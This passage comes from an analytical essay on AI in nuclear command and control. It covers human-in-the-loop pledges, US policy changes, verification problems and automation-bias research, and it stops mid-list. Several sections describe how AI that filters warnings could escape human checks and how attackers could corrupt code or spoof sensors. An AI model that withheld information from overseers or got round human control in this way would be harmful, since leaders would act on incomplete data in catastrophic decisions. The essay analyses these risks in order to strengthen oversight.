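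An officer who could cancel the launch would be on the loop. Control would be more meaningful if the order also expired after a few hours and the president could withdraw it. If the president delegated the decision to a general instead of a computer, a human would still decide, but it would not be the president. A useful pledge must therefore specify who decides and when. The Air Force's software rules already do this on a small scale, since an authorisation code entered before a mission does not count as one of the two human affirmations that a launch requires.

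The hardest case is an AI that filters what the leader sees. Suppose a model condenses thousands of reports into ten and leaves out a report that the radars have detected nothing. The president then orders a launch. A human was in the loop for the decision but lacked the information to make it well. A human on the loop would help only if they checked what the model had left out.

Ordinary programs and staff already filter what reaches the president. A reviewer can check an ordinary program by reading its fixed threshold, but has no way to read a learned model's reasons for leaving something out. A pledge that covers only the decision to launch does not restrict a model that filters information.

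### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association has collected most of the official wording:

| Who and when | Wording | Form | Does it cover the information leaders receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy | Not explicitly |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint diplomatic paper | Yes |
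| United States, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use | Nuclear Posture Review | Yes |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement by the two presidents | No |
| US Congress, defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions takes "positive human actions" | Law | No |
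| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | White paper | Not explicitly |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Speech | No |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | Report to a treaty conference | Yes |
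| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear matters (unofficial translation) | Report to the same conference | Unclear |

Pakistan has said it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges every nuclear-armed state to do the same. It also endorsed a 2024 summit document with the "informing and executing" wording, as did the United States, Britain and France. The association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

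Even the broadest wording can be interpreted in different ways. The American pledge of 2022 applies to "critical" actions, and officials could decide that sorting data for the president is not critical. But the pledge covers carrying out an order as well as giving one, so it would probably rule out an AI that could veto a launch by itself.

None of these pledges is a treaty, and only the congressional one is law. The provision, section 1638, is a statement of policy about what AI "should not" compromise, so it would be hard to enforce in court. But a president cannot repeal it alone, whereas an administration can rewrite a posture review. Congress did not pass a stricter bill, introduced in 2023, that would have banned government spending "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system".

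In 2026 a Senate panel approved a definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons in general. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, systems would have to record how they selected targets and let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. Similar records would help investigators find out what an AI adviser had left out, but the proposal covers only weapons.

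United Nations General Assembly resolution 79/239 addresses military AI but does not bind states. In its response to the resolution, Russia called human control "an important constraint". It also opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control", "reliability" and "explainability" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology was not yet fully studied. This objection depends on the state of the technology, so it could change as AI improves.

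Some states without nuclear weapons dislike the principle for a different reason. They fear that insisting on a human decision might make the use of nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that the United States left a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons out of its 2023 declaration on military AI after such objections.

### Memorandum 11

In October 2024 President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which ordered a separate framework to list prohibited uses of AI. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from using AI with the "intent or purpose" of removing a human from the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The memorandum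 itself had no rule about launching nuclear weapons.

The condition about intent weakened the rule. An agency that installed AI to speed up warning might not have broken the rule, even if it left its analysts too little time to check the results.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework existed to carry out the Biden memorandum, so it almost certainly lapsed too. The public text of NSPM-11 never mentions nuclear weapons, so the administration's public AI policy no longer contains the nuclear safeguard or a replacement for it. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which might contain a similar rule.

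Other policies still keep a human in the loop. Section 1638 remains law, and Memorandum 11 does not withdraw the pledge that the administration had repeated to the treaty conference a month earlier. But the law covers only the execution of an order. The public promise to keep humans involved in informing the president now depends on the 2022 posture review and the May 2026 report, and officials can change both policies without Congress. According to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), the Pentagon is already conducting a new review of nuclear strategy.

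The framework also had rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks, including to national security. A model that summarised attack warnings would very probably have qualified. Agencies had to test such systems in realistic conditions, train their operators and guard against overreliance. Where practicable, each system also needed an independent review. These requirements dealt with the filtering problem more directly than the launch rule did, and they presumably lapsed with that rule.

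Under Memorandum 11, agencies must ensure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and officials must write new testing methods and a new governance policy. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would meet that definition.

### The autonomous-weapons directive

Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.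 It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version since.

Even a strict update to the directive might do little to regulate AI used in nuclear warning. The version before the update did not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably would not have covered a model that analyses satellite data or advises the president.

The Pentagon's plans for conventional targeting already go beyond keeping a human in the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The story does not mention nuclear weapons, but the Pentagon wants to connect nuclear command with its other command systems,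 so software designed to act under human monitoring could end up supplying information to nuclear commanders.

### Can a state check itself?

A state can check much of its own launch equipment. Engineers can trace every route to a launch signal and prove that the gate never sends one unless both consents are on. But the proof doesn't establish that a person turned them on. If somebody later connected a computer to the two consent inputs, the gate would still follow its rule, but no human would be deciding. Inspectors would have to examine the wiring and procedures as well as the code, and examine them all again after every change.

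It is much harder to check whether people really control the information. An inspector can confirm that an officer signs off each AI assessment, but the officer may have signed without questioning it. A better test would be to plant errors in the AI's output during exercises and count how many the staff catch. The exercises would need to run on separate equipment, because in 1979 test data fed into NORAD's live warning computers produced a false warning of a Soviet missile attack.

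The Pentagon's record with AI in general is not very encouraging. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review of ten AI projects out of more than 300. Officials on four of the projects said the requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach staff about the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

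Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and KJZZ does not identify any as nuclear. Launch software also has much stricter independent checks than these projects. But the public rules have no comparable check for warning software, which is where AI is most likely to enter nuclear command, so the Pentagon is probably least able to verify its pledge there.

### Can a rival check?

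A rival would find this far harder. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that states are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces, because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons.

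A rule that a human must decide is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. A system with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless somebody objects, and the difference may be one setting in a program. Inspectors could confirm that the program matched an approved copy, but its owners could change it soon after the inspectors left. Permanent monitoring would solve that problem, but a government would have to let a rival install equipment inside its command system. Letting inspectors read the code could also show them how to attack it. Inspecting software would not reveal an order that delegated authority in advance and existed only on paper.

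An unverifiable pledge may still have value, because a state does not always gain by breaking it. A secret automatic launch system cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, and most leaders would not want to give up the launch decision. The temptation to break the pledge is greater with AI that informs leaders, because faster analysis is useful in itself and a government may not see using it as breaking a promise. Su and colleagues expect states to remain inclined to put more AI into their command systems because of the strategic advantage it might bring.

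### Proposals from SIPRI and the Arms Control Association

Su and colleagues argue that the principle of human control needs practical measures behind it, and they propose many small ones rather than a single treaty:

- Each state would publish its strategy for using AI in its nuclear forces, and the UN Security Council might endorse a joint declaration.
- National regulators would set stricter standards for riskier uses, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian ones.
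- Rivals would set up hotlines for incidents involving AI.
- States would agree on rules of conduct for AI-enabled forces, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.
- An international ban would cover autonomous nuclear weapon systems.

The proposals do not include an inspection scheme. Rules of conduct have the least need for one, because a navy can see how a rival's drone behaves without reading its software. Observation would not work for launch decisions, because a rival would see a breach only once the missiles were in the air.

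Su and colleagues write that no autonomous nuclear system is thought to be in operation yet, so the ban would not require states to give up anything in service. Russia might still object, because it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The ban might also have to cover every autonomous craft that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because states could otherwise avoid it by calling their craft conventional. Armed forces that rely on drones would probably resist so broad a ban. Even the broader ban would not affect an AI that filters information for a human decision-maker.

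The Arms Control Association puts more emphasis on negotiations between the nuclear powers. Its director, Daryl Kimball, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" and wants sustained talks on arms control and risk reduction that cover AI. In July 2026 the association took part in a meeting at the Vatican with Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and experts from AI companies. In their Rome Declaration, the participants called on governments, AI developers and researchers "to act now". *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in the association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

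Both organisations therefore want more than a promise, but they differ on where to begin. Su and colleagues consider a dedicated forum on AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic while the nuclear powers distrust each other. They would use existing meetings and, because the systems are so secret, leave much of the detail to national rules. A government could adopt such rules at once, but its rivals would have little reason to trust them. Negotiated safeguards could earn more trust, but in July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

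## The argument that high-assurance software lowers the risk

Few specialists make the whole case for high-assurance software in one place, but several defend parts of it. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. Some routes to accidental war run through faulty or subverted code.
2. High assurance closes many of those routes.
3. Leaders who trust that an order will get through after an attack feel less need to launch on warning.
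4. A rival who believes the other side's controls are sound has less reason to fear an unauthorised strike.

Better code could prevent some accidents even if no leader or rival ever behaved differently because of it.

### Faulty and subverted code

Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, describe two ways to attack the code, by corrupting a component in the supply chain or by feeding false data into the warning system. They expect a major nuclear power to hide real missiles, which would shorten the time for a response. A terrorist group or a weaker state would be more likely to fake an attack, perhaps to start a war between two larger powers. Blair thought a cyberattack that directly launched Minuteman missiles was far less likely but possible, because the missiles respond to a short stream of correct code whoever sends it.

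Nobody knows how much of the total risk involves code. RAND uses fault trees to study three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war: a false alarm from an early-warning system, a conventional war near Russia that escalates, and a false report of attack from Russia's "Dead Hand" retaliation system. Better code might prevent some of the false alarms and false reports, but a conventional war could escalate even if all the software worked.

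Adam Lowther and Derek Williams object that the existing safeguards have always worked. In *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks, they point out that none of 32 American nuclear weapon accidents caused a nuclear detonation or a war, and that when one layer of the warning system failed, another caught the error. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes never line up. Falcone and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that launch on warning lets the holes line up, because it encourages people to trust the first report too much. The safety record is also weaker evidence about sabotage than about accidents, because an attacker would look for a path through every layer.

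### What better code would stop

Wick and the Sandia researchers argue that high assurance can close many of these routes. Armstrong and colleagues hope to free weapon controls from the cyberattacks and subversion that affect ordinary digital systems. Proof can rule out many such attacks, but a verified receiver would still accept a stolen code.

Proof can also guard against some human errors. According to Blair, a launch crew that entered one wrong digit could switch war plans and destroy Moscow instead of missiles in Siberia. A program could compare the crew's entry with the plan number in the order:

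G (Launch → PlanEntered = PlanOrdered)

Engineers could prove that a launch console follows this rule, but the proof would not help if the Pentagon's command centre had put the wrong plan in the order.

A harder problem is that people change the controls in a crisis. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, explains that armed forces concentrate on preventing unauthorised use in peacetime, but shift towards making sure that orders get through as war approaches. No leader can fully plan or direct this shift, because units around the world respond to their own circumstances. Software could enforce the same checks at every level of alert, but it could not stop officers from handing out codes early.

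### Why a president might wait

Blair wrote that prompt launch is no substitute for weapons and command links that can survive a first strike. Winnefeld (2019), a former commander of NORAD, warns that time pressure could lead a president to respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack.

A simple model shows when waiting makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is real, and *q* the chance that an order to retaliate would still get through after the attack. *F* is the harm from launching on a false warning, and *L* is the harm from being unable to answer a real attack. Waiting is better when:

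*p*(1 − *q*)*L* < (1 − *p*)*F*

Suppose the president thinks the warning is 90 percent likely to be real and considers the two harms equal. Waiting is then better only if *q* is above about 89 percent. If the president considers a launch on a false warning twice as bad as the other harm, *q* only has to be above about 78 percent.

Software is only one part of *q*. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that enough command posts and links survive, and a 90 percent chance that the software on them works. An order would then get through about 86 percent of the time, which is too low to favor waiting if the president considers the harms equal. Perfect software would raise the figure to 95 percent, and the president should then wait. But if there is only a 50 percent chance that enough posts and links survive, perfect software raises *q* from 45 to 50 percent, and launching at once still looks better.

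Studies of command vulnerability suggest that the main problem has been the command system's survival under attack, not its software. Steinbruner estimated that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's weapons, or 100 to 500 warheads from an arsenal of 10,000, could disable the other's command system. Blair, in *Strategic Command and Control*, argued that American strategists had concentrated on protecting the weapons and paid too little attention to the system that would direct them.

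Blair, who had seen the weaknesses at first hand, recalled that Looking Glass, the airborne command post, had a five-kilometre trailing antenna that tended to jam as it unwound. Scientists also predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would destroy the aircraft's electronics. Engineers have since protected the electronics of command aircraft, but in 2020 Blair still expected the command network to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, while submarines could last for months. Better software could help send an order over whichever routes still work, but it cannot fix physical faults such as a jammed antenna.

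### Has assured retaliation changed launch plans?

The Soviet Union provides the best evidence that a reliable command system can lower the risk. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reports that Soviet leaders considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate. They were fairly confident that many missiles would survive, but they could retaliate only if the command system could still send the order. So they built hardened silos, backup command centres and several communication routes.

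If the warning system reported an attack, Soviet leaders could send a "preliminary command", which enabled the launch equipment to carry an order but did not launch anything. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Their plans did not require most of the force to survive. One document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could destroy 80 American targets.

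Perimeter may have served the same purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which the Russian specialists Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov said that guaranteed revenge would calm leaders who might otherwise launch too soon. The Daily Parker's *Or, How I Learned To Stop Worrying* (2009) draws on the same article to explain that leaders could respond to an unclear radar signal by switching Perimeter on and waiting. But Podvig notes that Soviet documents show a fully automatic version had too little support among the leadership, and that the system never operated that way.

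Assured retaliation was only one reason for the Soviet choice. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most of the silos, and Soviet radars would have detected an attack too late to leave much time for a decision. Blair (1993) disputes the outcome, arguing in *The logic of accidental nuclear war* that both superpowers came to rely on launch on warning. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use after reliable data shows that a missile attack is on the way. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed.

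For decades the United States has had submarines that could survive a first strike, and it still keeps the option to launch on warning. This is not a counterexample if Blair was right about the command network, because the country then never had assured retaliation. Its weapons might have survived but not received an order to launch.

The US government has partly accepted that command and control affects decision time. According to Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review proposed new investment in command and control to give the president as much time as possible to decide. In 2013 the administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch on warning while keeping the ability to do it. But the 2010 review also rejected lower alert rates for missiles, because in a crisis an enemy might attack before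 the missiles were back on alert.

Lowther and Williams give a stronger reason why better command links might not change the posture. They say the option is mainly meant to deter an attack, not to save the missiles. If American missiles were off alert, Russia could fire at the silos, use satellites to see which had survived, and fire again at those. With missiles on alert, Russia has to commit many more warheads at the start and may still hit empty silos. On this view, the United States should keep the option even if every order were certain to get through.

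Lowther and Williams were responding to Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp's argument, in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, that the option to launch under attack makes the nuclear balance less stable. According to Lowther and Williams, the pair estimated that at least 100, and perhaps 200, silo missiles would survive a Russian strike anyway. The two positions allow a compromise in which a president keeps the option to deter an attack but is less likely to use it because the president trusts the command links.

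Launch arrangements also depend on politics and habit. Blair wrote that from Eisenhower to Reagan, senior officers had authority to launch if an attack cut them off from the president. Bill Clinton withdrew that authority in about 1993, although the command system was still vulnerable. This suggests that the end of the Cold War mattered more than any engineering improvement. General Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces, said that official policy was to absorb the first wave of an attack, but that the military never accepted this in its operations.

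Brown and Lewis therefore argue that a president who wants more time has to order plans in which forces wait days before retaliating. Better command links would make that order safer to give.

Winnefeld proposes a delayed response, and Falcone and colleagues develop the idea. As soon as a warning arrived, the president could order a strike for a later time, then cancel it if the warning proved false. The order would remain valid even if the president died. High-assurance software could help a great deal here, because both the order and the cancellation have to get through. An attacker might fake a convincing warning and then cut the communication links before the president could cancel the strike. Falcone and colleagues answer that other means of communication should still work, because no real warheads would have landed.

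Nuclear posture may also influence software. Blair claimed that officials waive the requirement for bug-free command systems so that the president can have prompt launch options. If he is right, launch on warning is an obstacle to high assurance. Blair did not cite a document for this claim, and the classified rules for command systems may differ from his account.

### Showing a rival that the controls are sound

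A state has reason to care about its rivals' controls as well as its own. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that other countries' vulnerable command systems are a greater danger than the American system, because efforts to protect their arsenals could lead to accidental or unauthorised war.

But good controls do not reassure a rival who knows nothing about them. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Moscow never tried to explain its command procedures to Washington, and Podvig doubts that an explanation would have worked. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, the promise met considerable scepticism.

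The history of permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, shows how hard it is to share such safeguards. According to the National Security Archive, the United States wanted the locks to stop an ally from seizing a weapon or a disturbed person from trying to fire one. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought every new nuclear state should have them. In *No PALs For Paks*, Lewis (2007) cites articles by Dan Caldwell (1987) and Gregory Giles (1993) as the best arguments for sharing the locks.

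In practice, Washington shared ideas more readily than equipment, as Sanger and Broad (2007), in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, recount:

- **France:** From the early 1970s, American scientists listened to French descriptions of warhead designs and indicated whether they were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance".
- **Russia:** After the Cold War, both countries declassified some warhead information so that they could exchange safety and security methods.
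- **China:** In the early 1990s the Clinton administration refused to share the locks, fearing that they would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked.
- **Pakistan:** After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration decided that the law did not allow it to share the locks. It spent almost $100 million on other help, such as training, fences and detection equipment.

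Columbia Journalism Review notes a 2004 NBC report that the United States was helping Pakistan develop such locks, which might be true if the United States shared only ideas.

Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a secret "kill switch". They often refused to show where or how they used the equipment they did accept, so the Americans had to rely largely on their assurances. If the United States offered launch software to a rival, the rival would have similar suspicions. But it could check the software, unlike a sealed lock, by reading the source code, rerunning the proofs and compiling the program with its own tools. Explaining how the locks work is also less risky than handing them over. A well-designed lock should stay secure even if a thief knows everything except the code, but a full set of drawings could reveal how to build a better warhead.

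A state can help a rival build good controls without showing that its own are good. To show this, it could publish its rules, as the Air Force does, or a verified design with its proof. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In principle, such a proof could show that a secret program never launches missiles if one consent is missing. None of these methods would show that the missiles actually run that program, or that there is no other way to launch them.

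A system that rivals share would be the easiest place to start. Wick wrote with one in mind, a proposed crisis hotline called CATALINK. Each government could inspect the whole design and check its own copy. This would build some trust in the hotline, but would not show how any government controls its missiles.

Trust in a rival's controls could also be dangerous. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, because they would presumably have considered it an accident. If they had believed that American controls were perfect, they would have had to treat the missile as deliberate. Good controls would still make an accidental launch less likely, so they probably help overall as long as nobody believes they are perfect.

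### Old software, mechanical locks and people

The case for high-assurance software is strongest when it is compared with the software in use today. Blair described the American command system as an ageing patchwork of separate parts, and some of its software predates current rules. Replacing a program with a verified one that does the same job should make the system safer. The case is weaker if the replacement also adds features and connections.

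Simple mechanical barriers can be better still. An engineer can inspect an entire mechanical lock, which has no compiler or network for an attacker to corrupt. Storing warheads away from their missiles is even stronger protection. Podvig describes how the Soviet Union did this with its early nuclear warheads. Launching one without permission would have required specialists to release a warhead, move it and attach it. No software can match this protection, but separation makes a quick launch impossible, and a strike on the storage site could destroy the weapons.

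Human procedures are less dependable. In about 1960, Agnew helped inspect American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft in Europe and found a single young American sentry guarding an aircraft that was ready to take off. The sentry said he would shoot the foreign pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. A coded lock was clearly better than this arrangement. But in the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, people were better than software at judging whether the data made sense.

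So the right baseline depends on the job. A mechanical switch may be enough to block a signal, but it cannot check the codes in an encrypted order that might arrive by several routes. High-assurance software is most useful for jobs like this, which are too complex for a mechanical device but simple enough for engineers to specify exactly.

### A learned model in the same job

For checking launch orders, where the rules are exact, deterministic code is clearly better than a learned model.

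There are no such exact rules for recognising an attack, but developers would also struggle to train a model to do it. Falcone and colleagues explain that missile launches are too rare to provide enough training data, so developers would have to use simulations based on intelligence about other countries' missiles. A model trained too narrowly on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misjudge a new North Korean one.

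The rarity of attacks also makes a model look better than it is. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right on all of the roughly 20,000 days since the early 1970s. Falcone and colleagues warn that a long run of correct answers could lead operators to trust a model too much, especially if it shows them its conclusion without the sensor data.

A hand-written rule would have the same misleading record. It would be easier to check than a model, but not necessarily right more often.

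### If every premise were true

If all four premises were true, governments should spend more on secure command links and verified controls, then use the extra time to move away from launch on warning. They should also explain their controls to rivals as far as secrecy allows.

The largest benefit would probably come from the change in launch policy. If faulty or subverted code accounted for a fifth of the risk of accidental nuclear war, and high assurance prevented four-fifths of those cases, the total risk would fall by 16 percent. If leaders also waited for proof of an attack, they would be much less likely to launch on any false warning, including those that verifying the code could not have prevented, such as warnings caused by sunlight or a research rocket.

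## The argument that high-assurance software raises the risk

Critics of high-assurance software in nuclear command worry that even a faultless program can make the whole system more dangerous because of what governments and crews do once they trust it. In their view, leaders give more tasks to a program with a good record, and the people who used to check those tasks lose the time or the habit of doing so. Nobody is then left to notice when the program follows a rule that does not fit the situation.

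### Giving trusted software more to do

Distrust of computers has discouraged governments from automating nuclear decisions. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that American leaders were reluctant to let early automated systems assess attacks or decide on launches because a failure would have had such dramatic consequences. In 2024 the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces also objected that the technology was not yet fully studied. If unreliability is the main reason not to delegate, better software removes that reason.

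Opinions can also change quickly. Chris McGuire, the former State Department expert, told ChinaTalk that in mid-2021 Pentagon officials found it odd to promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, because they could not see why anyone would want to use it that way. Five years later, Agahi reports, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was planning software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and point out connections that analysts might miss. The software would inform people, not launch weapons, but it would do work that analysts do now.

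However, governments also delegate to software that is not highly assured. The New Republic reports that Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions, made about 32,000 predictions with one of its products in 2023 and got about 25,000 (78 percent) right. Rhombus replies that its software has also calmed a crisis by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation, though it looked like it.

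Fear of being unable to retaliate may do more than trust in software to make governments delegate launch decisions. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan let senior officers launch nuclear weapons if an attack cut the officers off from the president, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, its backup system for retaliation, because a first strike might have destroyed its command posts. Neither government was responding to a breakthrough in software quality. Trust in the software still affects how much a government is willing to delegate, so better software could tip the decision for a government that already wants to delegate, but it is unlikely to cause delegation by itself.

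### Losing the time to doubt

People caught the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 by comparing sources that disagreed. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) explains that duty officers could check NORAD's analysis against raw readings from some of the sensors, and that four centres conferred whenever there were signs of a threat. A program that merged the readings and the analysis into a single assessment would save time, but it could hide the kind of disagreement that exposed those errors.

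Conventional targeting shows how much human checking can disappear. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in an American army corps, using the Maven Smart System's AI to help identify targets, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, commanders reportedly received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Agahi cites that war as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, giving the example of a strike on an elementary school in Minab that killed more than 150 people.

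Faster software could instead give people more time. If a program completes in ten seconds an analysis that takes staff three minutes, the president could gain almost three minutes to think, depending on how the government uses the time saved. In Iran, the American military used the time it saved to attack thousands of targets quickly. Warning officers don't have a list of targets to work through, so the comparison probably overstates the danger, but a government could still use the time saved to cut staff or to plan on warnings arriving later.

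Software can also take over some of the checking. A program can compare every outgoing message with its source without fatigue affecting the result. It is much worse at recognizing a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983, when the data looked convincing but an attack with five missiles made no sense. Delegating checks to software is therefore riskiest when the reason for doubt lies outside the data.

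### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Both have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths. The automated systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from enemy had failed, and the crews normally left the automatic settings on. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

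Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

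Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI:

- 20 percent for those who knew least;
- 25 percent at its peak, among people with a middling background;
- 16 percent for those who knew most.

People who had done well in practice were less easily swayed. But even those with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20 percent of the time when advised by an AI described as "tested", and 16 percent when it was described as still in training. Both AIs were equally likely to be wrong, so the label was no reason to trust one more than the other. The same could happen with high-assurance software, where a certificate that covers only the code might lead people to trust a warning that the code passes on.

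Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, so Kahn and colleagues measured how often people switched to a wrong one. In 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the civilians 9 percent. Those percentages are of all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, and after adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimates are 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians.

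Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI help. That may be true, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The adjusted estimates account for this difference in accuracy, but the civilians also answered three years before the cadets, when ChatGPT had not yet been released.

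By the study's count, both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but the count is doubtful, so it is weak evidence that distrust is the bigger problem. The cadets faced roughly 520 easier rounds with an AI adviser, and the study's figures cover 516. The count therefore seems to include nearly all of those rounds, even ones in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

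Neither experiment tests how people treat a machine that is almost always right, because the adviser was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite better evidence, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera. It found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied, so reliable machines seem to make people less watchful.

How much this matters depends on which error the machine makes. If it wrongly reports that no attack is coming, a president who believes it loses the chance to launch early but can still retaliate with submarines. But a president who believes a false report of an attack may start a war.

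### Rules that cannot make exceptions

A deterministic program responds the same way to every case that meets its conditions. Soviet leaders might have treated a single nuclear explosion as an accident and not retaliated, as Podvig notes, but a program written to retaliate after any explosion would have done so.

Raising the threshold creates other problems. Suppose a computer launches after five nuclear explosions on national soil. A rival who knows the rule can attack with four weapons without triggering a launch. If the rule is kept secret to prevent this, a rival might use six in what was meant to be a limited strike and set off an all-out response.

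The programmers could have the computer pick the threshold at random, so that a rival could never be sure that four explosions would not trigger a launch. Engineers could still prove that the program never launches after fewer than, say, three explosions. But an attacker might misjudge the risk, and the response would be unpredictable by design. A better answer is to have the program refer unclear cases to a person, but this does not help in a system designed to work when nobody is left to ask.

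An attacker who knows the system's rule also knows what to fake. O'Brien (2019) argues in *Whither Skynet?* that a rival has every incentive to flood sensors with misleading data before a crisis, and that the sensors and networks may be under attack during one. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AI's mastery of the board game Go. O'Brien replies that both Go players know for certain which stones are on the board, even if one is hiding a plan.

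Two rules can also be reasonable separately and dangerous together. Suppose two rivals each have five alert levels and the same program: if the other side is at a higher level, go one level above it. Both start at level one. A faulty sensor then tells country A that B is at level two:

1. A goes to level three.
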